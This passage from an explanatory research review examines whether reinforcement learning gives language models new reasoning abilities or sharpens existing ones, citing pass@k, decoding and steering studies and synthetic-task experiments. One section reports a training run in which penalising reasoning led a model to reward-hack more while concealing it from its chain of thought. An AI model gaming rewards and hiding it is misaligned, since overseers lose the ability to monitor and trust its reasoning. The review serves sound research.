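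Each trained model then faced only the problems that its own base model had failed:

| Trained model | Training | Problems its base failed | Solved within 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | reinforcement learning | 115 | 5.2% |
| ProRL, first version | reinforcement learning | 115 | 7.8% |
| ProRL, second version | longer reinforcement learning | 115 | 9.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | reinforcement learning | 99 | 21.2% |
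| Qwen3-4B | distillation | 112 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | distillation | 116 | 66.4% |

With the extra training between the two ProRL versions, the model solved two more problems. Skywork-OR1 did better. Mayilvahanan and colleagues link this to its higher sampling temperature and control of entropy, though it also started from a larger model. Distillation did far better than any reinforcement learning run, but the models and training data differed too much for a direct comparison.

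Even the small gains may be partly luck, because the test selects problems on which the base model happened to fail. If the base model's true success rate on a problem is 0.1%, it has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts and a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in another 1,024. A second run of the base model could therefore appear to expand the set of problems it can solve, without further training. Comparing each trained model with a second run of its base model would correct for this.

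### New solutions, or finished ones

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, corrects for luck by counting in both directions. The study compares 20 published models with the models they were trained from, all of which already wrote long chains of thought. It divides each gain in accuracy into three parts:

- Finishing is the gain from giving an answer before the token limit.
- Reliability is the gain from being right more often among finished answers.
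- Reach is the trained model's score on problems where the starting model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems where the reverse happened.

The subtraction matters because a model often fails all eight attempts at a problem it can solve. On physics problems with a limit of 16,000 tokens, there were 392 cases where only the trained model solved the problem and 457 where only the starting model did. Taken alone, the 392 cases would look like new abilities.

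Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. On recent competition mathematics, where the starting models usually finished in time, reliability added about 8 points on average and finishing slightly lowered the score. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. Only five still met that description after more sampling and a reading of the solutions. The largest group had 121 problems, and the starting model solved 87 of them when it had 56 more attempts.

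A token limit can make a trained model seem able to solve new problems when it has only become better at finishing its answers within the limit. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing more answers accounted for 82% of the change in scores. Yang took the problems on which the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens and gave the starting models 64,000. The starting models' score rose from 44% to 80%, above the 68% that the trained models scored at the short limit. For the second version of ProRL, the entire gain on physics at its 8,000-token training limit came from finishing more answers. If problems count as beyond the starting model even when some of its attempts ran out of tokens, ProRL's reach becomes 6.7 points.

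These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning on already distilled models mostly makes them more likely to produce solutions they could already find. They are weaker evidence about training from an ordinary base model, which has more left to learn.

### Adding a teacher at the boundary

Cai and colleagues tried to produce expansion deliberately, using a teacher model to get the model started on problems where every rollout fails. Each of three rounds has the following steps:

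1. **Locate the boundary.** The model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem. Problems it first solves after 33 to 256 attempts are "Frontier", and those it never solves are "Beyond".
2. **Add a few solutions.** A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 Frontier and Beyond problems, and the model learns to imitate them.
3. **Reinforce.** Ordinary GRPO follows, on a range of problems chosen to include hard ones while leaving enough that the model can sometimes solve.

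In tests of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models. With ordinary RLVR, it fell by 0.5 points.

The −0.5 is an average of large changes in both directions. Ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 by 24.4 points, slightly more than the curriculum did. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@256 on MATH-500 by 18.2 points. Whether RLVR narrows the range of problems a model can solve seems to depend heavily on the model.

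Reinforcement learning alone did not produce the 9.8 points, since the teacher supplied solutions that the model had not found. Cai and colleagues did not test the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so the two contributions cannot be separated. The teacher supplied only a few dozen solutions per round, far fewer than distillation normally uses, but the single-problem experiments showed that even a few examples can teach a model to finish and format its answers.

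Some of the starting scores suggest that this happened. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge olympiad-style reasoning, scored 0% on AIME 2024 and 15.2% on MATH-500 with one attempt. A reasoning model scores that low when its answers are cut off, and Cai and colleagues do not report a token limit.

They also count individual problems. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts, the trained models solved 226. The total number of such failures fell only to 350, because the trained models failed every attempt in 38 cases where the base model had succeeded at least once. These counts are less reliable than the percentages, because the two don't always agree. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems, but the reported count is 86.

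### Limits of pass@k

Lucky guesses inflate pass@k most when answers are short and models get many attempts, as on AIME. A program is much less likely to pass thorough tests by luck, yet results on competitive programming also conflict. Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised pass@k even at large k for two distilled models, whereas Yue and colleagues, testing other models, found that the base models overtook the trained ones as k grew. Lucky guesses therefore cannot explain the whole disagreement.

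Sampling settings can move the point where the base and trained models' pass@k curves cross, or remove the crossing. Yue and colleagues found that the base model got worse at temperatures above 1.0, while the trained model stayed fairly stable. Cheng and colleagues raised their trained model's pass@k at large k by increasing the temperature or keeping more unlikely tokens.

The prompt also affects the comparison. A prompt poorly suited to the base model lowers its score less at large k than at one attempt, since only one of the k attempts has to produce a readable solution. A poor prompt can therefore exaggerate both the gain from training at one attempt and the base model's recovery at large k.

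Finally, every test stops after a limited number of attempts. Cai and colleagues calculate how high the true success rate could still be, with 95% confidence, after a run of independent failures. Their formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/k), gives:

| Failed attempts | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% |

Training can reinforce useful steps that are much too rare for these tests to detect. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run included more than five million rollouts, so a step that the base model took once in 100,000 rollouts would have appeared about 50 times. Reinforcing that step could enable the trained model to solve a problem that the base model had failed 1,024 times. This would count as expansion by the definition used here, even though the step came from the base model.

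## Experiments that alter what the model writes

Comparing finished solutions can show that a trained model does better than its base model, but not which differences between the solutions matter. Training may change how a model begins a solution, how long it writes, how often it writes "wait", and its choice of words in hundreds of other places. Researchers can test these differences separately by inserting a word, replacing a token or cutting the reasoning short while the model writes, then checking the effect on the answer.

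### Borrowing the trained model's choices

Yue and colleagues' perplexity test could have missed a few decisive tokens among thousands of ordinary ones. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for such tokens directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on the DAPO problems, without supervised fine-tuning. Training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each.

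They then wrote a decoder, a program that chooses each token from the models' probabilities, to combine the two models within one solution:

1. Both models process the problem and the solution so far.
2. The decoder compares the token that each model considers most probable.
3. If the two tokens are the same, the decoder samples the next token from the base model as usual.
4. If they differ, it inserts the trained model's token.

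The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and accuracy rose to 18.4%. That increase was 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the decoder recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, one of them from the Llama family.

### The opening word and the later choices

All 1,920 combined AIME solutions began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, so Zhang and colleagues made the base model begin with "Alright" and write the rest without help. They also ran a control that kept "Alright" and found the disagreements in the same way, but inserted the base model's most probable token at each one.

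| Method | AIME accuracy | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | – |
| Base model, opening with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Same opening, base model's top token at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's token at disagreements | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The later replacements added 5.2 points to the effect of the opening. Whenever the models disagree, the decoder both stops sampling at random and uses the trained model's token, and either change could explain the gain. In the control, the decoder made only the first change, by choosing the base model's top token, and this gave 1.5 points. Switching to the trained model's token gave the other 3.7.

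The 35% accuracy with the opening "Alright" is a rough figure. Extending the opening to "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's accuracy varied between 8.2% and 10.3% across runs. The word may also have corrected a problem with the prompt. In 43% of the combined solutions, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", a chat template label that doesn't belong in a solution. Wu and colleagues had found that chat templates lower the scores of Qwen base models. Testing an unrelated opening word would show how much of the effect is specific to "Alright".

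Inserting "Wait" by rule made the base model worse. The word was an obvious candidate for explaining the later gain, because the trained model wrote it 5.7 times per solution and the base model 0.3 times. Forcing "Wait" when the model started a new section after a formula lowered accuracy to 4.5%. Forcing it whenever it was among the five most probable tokens gave 6.3%, and all 282 solutions with six or more insertions were wrong. Some of these were probably going badly already, since "Wait" is a more probable token when a solution is in trouble. Making "Re", the start of words such as "Re-examining", more probable did not help either.

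A problem from the 2025 AIME shows why timing matters. The task is to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0, which gives one family of 67 pairs and another of 51. The pair (0, 0) belongs to both, so the answer is 117. The base model failed all 16 attempts, twice by answering 118. In one combined solution, the text had reached a total of 118, and the base model's most probable continuation was a new section heading. The decoder inserted the trained model's "Wait" instead, and the solution continued with a check for overlap, written mostly by the base model, that corrected the total to 117.

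Inserting an expression of doubt in the right place doesn't always help. On the rhombus problem that Wen and colleagues used as an example of a lucky guess, the decoder inserted "Wait" just after the model had placed the diagonals on the coordinate axes. The model then correctly wrote that this assumption might not hold, but it kept the assumption and reached a wrong answer.

Such words were also a small share of the changes. Zhang and colleagues classified 9,099 replacements in 38 successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. Of these, 2.6% were openings, pauses and "Re", and 75% were ordinary changes of wording. Another 202 replaced one number with another, sometimes correcting a value that the problem ruled out.

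### More problems solved in 256 attempts

With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems and the trained model 61.4%, so the trained model's early lead had disappeared, as in Yue and colleagues' tests. The combined decoder solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model has a confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance, with an interval of −0.3 to 10.7 points.

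Zhang and colleagues also tested a mixture that wrote each solution entirely with one model, choosing the trained model 92% of the time. It matched the combined decoder's accuracy of 19.0% but solved fewer of the problems in 256 attempts (61.5%). The benefit therefore seems to come from combining the models within a solution. This takes more computation, because the decoder runs both models for every token.

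These scores are based only on answers, not reasoning, so lucky guesses may contribute. In 16 attempts at a problem, the combined decoder gave 8.8 different answers on average, compared with 8.0 for the trained model and 9.4 for the base model. More varied guessing could explain part of the combined decoder's lead over the trained model, but not its lead over the base model, whose answers varied more. The result suggests that the loss of variety in RLVR can be partly separated from the better choices the model learns.

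### Sharpening the base model without training

If training only made a base model's probable solutions more probable, a sampling program might achieve the same effect directly. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed power sampling, which draws each complete solution y with a probability proportional to

P(y | x)^α

They set α to 4, so a solution that is twice as probable as another under the base model becomes 16 times as probable.

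Lowering the temperature differs from power sampling because it sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a solution can start with token A (probability 40%) or token B (60%). A has only one possible continuation, while B has three equally likely ones, so each complete solution starting with B has a probability of 20%. If token probabilities are raised to the fourth power, low-temperature sampling starts with A only 16% of the time. Power sampling applies the same exponent to complete solutions and starts with A 84% of the time, because the single solution starting with A is the most probable, at 40%.

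Nobody can calculate P(y | x)^α for every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate it with a standard statistical method called Metropolis–Hastings:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the old and new versions' probabilities under the base model, corrected for how likely each rewrite was. It keeps the new version if the comparison favours it, and sometimes even if it doesn't.
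4. After ten rewrites, the model adds the next block.

On MATH-500, power sampling used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but it required no training, answer key or verifier. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after GRPO training on mathematics. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it scored 57.3% with power sampling and 53.7% after the same GRPO training.

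Low temperature alone raised the MATH-500 score to 69.0%, which accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained with power sampling. The starting score may also be understated, since this model scored 66.8% under other test conditions.

Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling on newer models and harder problems, using ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 as the baseline. On MATH-500, it added 2.4 to 3.5 points for three base models, or 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME, it did not consistently improve accuracy. With Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 13.8% on the 2025 exam but fell from 10.0% to 9.6% on the 2024 exam, and with Qwen3-8B-Base it fell on both. Taking the most probable token every time did about as well or better in all four cases.

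Power sampling also raised the share of long AIME solutions without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favours probable text can also favour repetition. The approximation may also have been worse in this test because the blocks were longer. Zhang and colleagues kept Karan and Du's 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block but raised the token limit from 3,072 to 8,192, which lengthened each block from 192 to 512 tokens.

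Even if a perfect power sampler failed on AIME, that would not show that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen the base model. Power sampling favours solutions to which the base model assigns high probability, while a final-answer reward favours correct answers. If a model's most common solution is wrong and the right one appears in 1% of attempts, power sampling makes the right one even rarer. Reinforcement learning can make it common, but this is still sharpening because the base model already produced that solution.

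### Switching on existing habits

Other researchers changed the base model's internal state and left every token to the base model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, suggest that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use ways of reasoning that it already has. Their method has three steps:

1. A program sorts sentences from the trained model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories, using the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The categories are meant to capture operations such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
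2. For each category, the researchers find a set of numbers, called a category vector, that pushes the base model towards that kind of reasoning when they add it to the base model's activations.
3. While the base model writes a new solution, the trained model processes the same text. Where the two models' preferred tokens differ, the trained model's activations determine the category, and the program adds the matching vector to the base model.

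The researchers tested this steering on GSM8K, MATH-500 and another 1,000 MATH problems. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, it recovered an average of 76% of the gain from training, although they steered only 5% to 12% of the tokens. For four distilled models, the average was about 8%. (The paper's abstract gives 11%, which matches the average when a fifth model, trained with both methods, is included.) Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation teaches models new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning teaches them to make better use of those they already have.

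Controls on two of the models suggest that both the vectors and the categories matter. The full method recovered about 77% of the gain on GSM8K and MATH-500. It recovered 20% to 28% with randomly chosen categories, and with random vectors the steered model did worse than the base model.

The fairest comparison between the training methods involves two models built on Qwen2.5-32B. The one trained by reinforcement learning scored 95.8% on MATH-500 and the distilled one scored 97.5%, so their gains over the base model were similar. Steering recovered 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning but only 15% of the gain from distillation. This is strong evidence that the two methods change a model differently, but weaker evidence that only distillation adds new skills, because, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, their steering vectors may be poor at capturing what distillation changes.

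Some of the recovered gain may also have little to do with reasoning. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored slightly below the 7-billion-parameter one on all three tests, which suggests that something other than mathematical ability was lowering its scores. Steering also worked less well on harder problems. At 32 billion parameters, it recovered 94% of the gain from reinforcement learning on GSM8K's school word problems but 60% on MATH-500, where the steered model remained 14 points behind the trained one.

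Zhang and colleagues' results only partly fit this account. Fixed rules for "Wait" failed, as we would expect if timing matters. But most of the useful replacements were ordinary words and some were numbers, and choosing the right number involves more than choosing when to check.

### Do few changed tokens mean little learning?

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, changing 4% of the tokens meant inserting about 250 tokens per solution, and both models continued from the text that included them. The combined solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248. With that many changes, the inserted tokens could contribute a great deal to a solution even though they made up little of its text.

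Most of those choices probably don't affect the answer, so the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of what the model learned. The number of decisive choices matters more, along with how often the base model would have made them correctly. If a solution depends on five choices and the base model gets each right 40% of the time, it will get all five right in about 1% of attempts, and training that makes those choices reliable is sharpening. If the base model gets each right only 5% of the time, it will get all five right about once in three million attempts, and making the same choices reliable would count as expansion by any practical test.

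Zhang and colleagues found that the positions of the changes are easier to predict than their content. They trained a classifier, mainly on measures of the base model's confidence, to find the 10% of positions where the two models' probabilities differed most. It ranked one of these positions above one of the others about 97% to 98% of the time. But applying power sampling only at such positions left AIME accuracy at 9.8%, so knowing where the base model is uncertain was not enough to choose a better token.

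### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

Replacing tokens changed the AIME answers, so those answers must have depended to some extent on the text the model wrote. Because a final-answer reward doesn't require this dependence, it may not hold for every task.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this with two scores. Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on its chain of thought. The researchers cut the chain off after k of its T tokens and record p_k, the probability that the model then gives the answer it eventually gave. They compare this with p_T, the probability after the full chain:

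CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

The sum runs over every cut-off point. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are equal. Here, each distribution consists of the chances that the model will or won't give that answer. If the probability of the answer is 95% before the first word of reasoning and stays there throughout, CIR is zero.

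Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could get the answer from the chain of thought. The researchers delete the answer from the chain and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. Each problem scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't, and SR is the average over many problems. A vague plan such as "apply each operation in order" scores badly because it is useless without the question. The test is lenient, since a chain can pass with some steps missing.

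Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of task from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems. CIR fell on 19 of the 40, and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

Many of these tasks did not need written reasoning. On the tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the model did about as well, and on average slightly better, when Yu and colleagues trained it to answer directly. On the other tasks, it scored about 18 points higher when trained with reasoning. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

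Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. One was to fine-tune the model on worked reasoning from a stronger model, o3-mini, before reinforcement learning. They tried this on eight tasks where both CIR and SR had been near zero, and left the final answers out of the fine-tuning. Without this fine-tuning, CIR ended at about 0.05, SR below 0.1 and accuracy at about 30%. With 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65. Accuracy also tended to rise with more examples, reaching 63% in the best case.

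The other remedy needs no examples. It adds CIR or SR to the final-answer reward:

reward = correctness + CIR, or reward = correctness + SR

Training on either score generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise SR just by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also used a stricter version that removes restatements of the question, and that score rose too.

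However, a high CIR doesn't mean the reasoning is sound. One solution from a model trained with the CIR reward fills two lists with apparently arbitrary numbers and then states that the answer is 557. An answer can depend heavily on text like this because the model only has to copy the last number.

These models had only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and could use at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning. The results also looked different on harder mathematics. After training on the most difficult level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. This fits the pattern in the other tasks, where dependence on the reasoning increased when accuracy improved greatly.

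Even there, an answer can depend on text that is wrong. Yu and colleagues print a solution that the model wrote after this training, for a problem about the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The model described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), which also has an area of 4.5. Like a Miracle Step, the solution would earn full reward.

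### A penalty that reached the reasoning

If a reward covers the chain of thought, training can change what a model discloses without changing what it does. Google reported such a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

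Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

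In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which supports the explanation that the penalty caused the model's silence about them in the other run. The quoted account does not identify the tasks as mathematical, so the result is evidence about penalising written reasoning in general rather than in mathematics specifically.

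## Tasks built to lie beyond the base model

Developers pretrain language models on trillions of tokens of text, and outsiders rarely know what that text contains. If a trained model solves a problem that its base model kept failing, reinforcement learning may have taught it something new, or it may have brought out a method that the base model had learned in pretraining but almost never used. To tell which, some researchers build artificial tasks. They invent rules that appear on no web page, or pretrain a small model from scratch on text they generated, so they know what it had learned before reinforcement learning. They can also generate new problems at any difficulty and ask for answers that are hard to guess, such as a working program.

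### From 0% to 100% on one kind of puzzle

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about building factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of colours. A factory can remove the colour at the front of the tape and route the robot based on that colour, or add a colour to the end. The researchers invented a text language for describing factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have read the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot if its tape contains a given pattern, such as BRRR (one blue, then three reds).

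Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Those 12,800 failures make it very likely that its average success rate was below 0.03%. After training on 742 other puzzles of the same kind, it solved all 100, an improvement too large to be explained by luck.

Ordinary GRPO failed on these puzzles. A program earned a reward only if it passed every test case, and none did, so every group was a zero-advantage group. Sun and colleagues therefore began with partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. For example, a factory that accepts only tapes starting with BRRR is wrong, but it correctly handles those tapes and all tapes without the pattern, so GRPO can favour it over factories that pass fewer tests.

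Training with partial credit alone also stalled. The reward levelled off after about 100 steps, while fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. A nearly correct program already earns most of the reward, so the reward probably gave little incentive to fix the remaining cases.

The researchers then switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed, and then the success rate quickly rose to nearly 100%. They call this grokking, a term for sudden improvement after a long plateau. The model may still be learning during such a plateau. Each step sampled 768 programs, so even a success rate of 0.1% would produce a success in about half of the steps.

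Two responses to the BRRR puzzle, one from before training and one from after, show what changed. The model already had the right general plan before training, which was to track how much of the pattern had appeared. But its factory rejected any input at the first mismatch, so it would reject BBRRR at the second B, and its code left out labels that the language requires. The trained model's factory treats the second B as a possible new start and continues. At least on this puzzle, training made a familiar plan work in an unfamiliar language, which still counts as expansion under the definition used here.

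Partial credit did not work on a harder family of tasks, in which the factory must put given colours at the front of the tape but can add colours only at the end. The partial reward rose a little, but no program ever passed every test.

Training on easier puzzles first can sometimes replace partial credit. In another experiment, the model trained on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on the pattern puzzles. When the intermediate family also involved matching patterns, the model reached near-complete success on the pattern puzzles. When it involved reading colours as binary numbers, the success rate stayed low. The two families were about equally difficult, so the result depended on what the intermediate puzzles had in common with the pattern puzzles.

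### How far the skill carried

To test altered problems, Sun and colleagues used a different task, writing programs that predict where a ball bouncing inside a polygon will be at a given time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct could already solve some of the easiest versions, so a pass-or-fail reward was enough. After 300 steps on 6,000 basic problems, the results were:

| Test problems | Solved after training |
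|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | under 10% |
| Two trained features combined | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly | near 0% |

The model had solved almost none of the combined problems before training. In one of these, a container both rotates and moves, while the containers in the training problems did only one or the other. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining features is easier in programming because a program can merge two pieces of code, whereas the problems with repeating motions need a new idea.

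### Chaining school problems

In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built harder problems by linking questions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, so that each answer supplies a number for the next question. In one example, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, which comes to $10. Ten times that amount is the price of a wallet in the next question, which asks how much more a buyer with certain savings and gifts needs. The answer, 5, becomes the number of pages in a letter that someone writes to two friends twice a week, and the last question asks how many pages that person writes in a year. The model earns a reward only for the final answer, 1,040.

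The starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, answered 82.8% of single questions correctly. If errors were independent, it would solve 68.5% of two-question chains and 56.7% of three-question chains, but it solved only 35.1% and 20.1%. Chains therefore require something besides answering each question, such as carrying the right number from one question to the next. In one printed response, the starting model found that a purchase cost $20 and then used 5 instead of 20 in the next question.

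The researchers trained the model on chains of one to five questions in order of length, with 200 steps at each length. They compared it with a model trained on single questions for the same amount of computation:

| Questions in chain | Before training | Trained on single questions | Trained on chains in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 36.4% |
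| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

Motwani and colleagues tested models on chains of six to eight questions, which were longer than any in training. They report that the chain-trained model still did much better than the starting model at 128 attempts, while ordinary training on single questions gave no lasting lead.

The order of training also mattered. With the same computation, training only on five-question chains left accuracy on them at 1.5%, and mixing all five lengths left it at 0%. Training on shorter chains first raised accuracy on five-question chains from 3.6% at the start to 9.2% after the four-question stage. If all chains were equally hard, that increase would raise the share of 16-rollout groups with at least one success from about 44% to 79%.

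The gap widens as chains get longer, because every link has to be right. Motwani and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of such chains, that the number of rollouts needed to train directly on full-length chains grows exponentially with their length. Training on shorter chains first avoids this growth, because at each stage the model usually gets the earlier links right.

The gains on competition problems are less certain. Accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5% on AIME 2024 and from 64.2% to 69.2% on MATH-500, while ordinary training on single GSM8K questions reached 6.9% and 66.2%. But on AIME 2025 the two kinds of training ended at 3.0% and 2.7%, a difference of about a tenth of one problem. Contamination may have affected the AIME 2024 gain, since Wu and colleagues found signs of it in a related Qwen model for that exam but not for the 2025 one. The ordinary run also appears to have had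 only 200 steps, compared with 1,000 for the chain-trained model.

### Learning to combine known skills

Nobody knows how many multi-step problems the model in the GSM8K experiment had already seen. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) controlled the component skills directly by writing 25 functions that change a string of letters and giving them meaningless names such as func_16. If one function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, applying them in turn changes "balloon" to "balon" and then to "nolab".

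First, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does, by fine-tuning it on correct solutions with the definitions removed. Then they applied reinforcement learning with the definitions still hidden. They trained on some of the functions and tested on combinations of the others:

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
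| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

On problems with five functions, a model trained on problems with one or two functions led the fine-tuned starting model by 4 points at one attempt and by about 25 points at 1,024 attempts. On problems with one or two functions, its lead shrank as the number of attempts increased. The same training therefore seems to sharpen the model's existing ability on problems the starting model can already solve and to expand its ability on harder ones.

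Reinforcement learning also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. On three-function problems, the starting model ignored part of the combination in more than half of its responses. Training on pairs of functions eliminated that error, and most of the remaining failures came from applying a single function wrongly. Part of the improvement may have come from undoing a tendency to apply one function at a time, which the model had learned from about 116,000 fine-tuning examples. But rejection fine-tuning on pairs should also have corrected that tendency, and it helped much less.

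Practice at combining string functions also helped with Countdown, the arithmetic game. One model had learned Countdown's basic skills by fine-tuning. It solved 17% of three-number problems before reinforcement learning on strings, 20% after training on single functions, and 35% after training that included pairs of functions. A model without the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) examined the structure of Countdown solutions. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers than in training and used unfamiliar arrangements of operations. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and still struggled when most of the operations were on the right, as in a − (b ÷ (c + d)).

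Follow-up studies in 2026 support the main result but disagree about what the model needs beforehand. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, pretrained a model on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew everything it had seen. After reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. With rejection fine-tuning, the model improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

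In *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, knowing the separate skills was not enough. The task was to chain calculations in a finite number system. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts if fine-tuning had included two-part chains, but produced no improvement if the fine-tuning data had no chains. The results may differ because this study began reinforcement learning with three to five parts, while Yuan and colleagues began with two, where a model is more likely to succeed by chance. Llama had also read ordinary program code, which is full of combined functions.

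### What pretraining has to supply

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all of the training. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on generated word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step matched the known solution, which rules out most lucky guesses.

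They then applied GRPO to problems from four ranges of difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, accuracy rose but pass@128 did not, whichever range they trained on. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 points. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not reliably produce such gains.

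This resembles the three-step example in the theory of the update, where learning on easier problems makes a harder one reachable. It could also explain the falling pass@k that Yue and colleagues found on standard mathematics tests. If pretraining has already covered those problems well, reinforcement learning adds little except reliability.

Another experiment varied the setting of the stories, for example a zoo or a school. The models saw problems of every length in one setting but only two-operation problems in the other. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the longer reasoning to it. At 1%, the transfer worked even on problems with 20 operations. Pretraining used 10 billion tokens, so 1% still amounts to 100 million tokens of practice.

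Rewarding correct steps in addition to the final answer helped here too, raising accuracy by 4 to 5 points on problems that take 15 to 20 operations. One of the best mixtures gave correct steps 80% of the weight.

In each successful run, the model already had the component skills, the training problems were slightly harder than those it could solve reliably, and some rollouts earned more reward than others. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model usually fails on a single attempt but can solve given many, and updating the selection as the model improves. When even many attempts fail, developers need another source of reward, such as partial credit, easier related problems or the teacher solutions that Cai and colleagues used.

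### Do these tasks resemble mathematics?

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their task may not capture reasoning in which skills are harder to separate. Their problems also state which functions to combine and in what order, whereas finding the right combination is often most of the difficulty in a competition problem.

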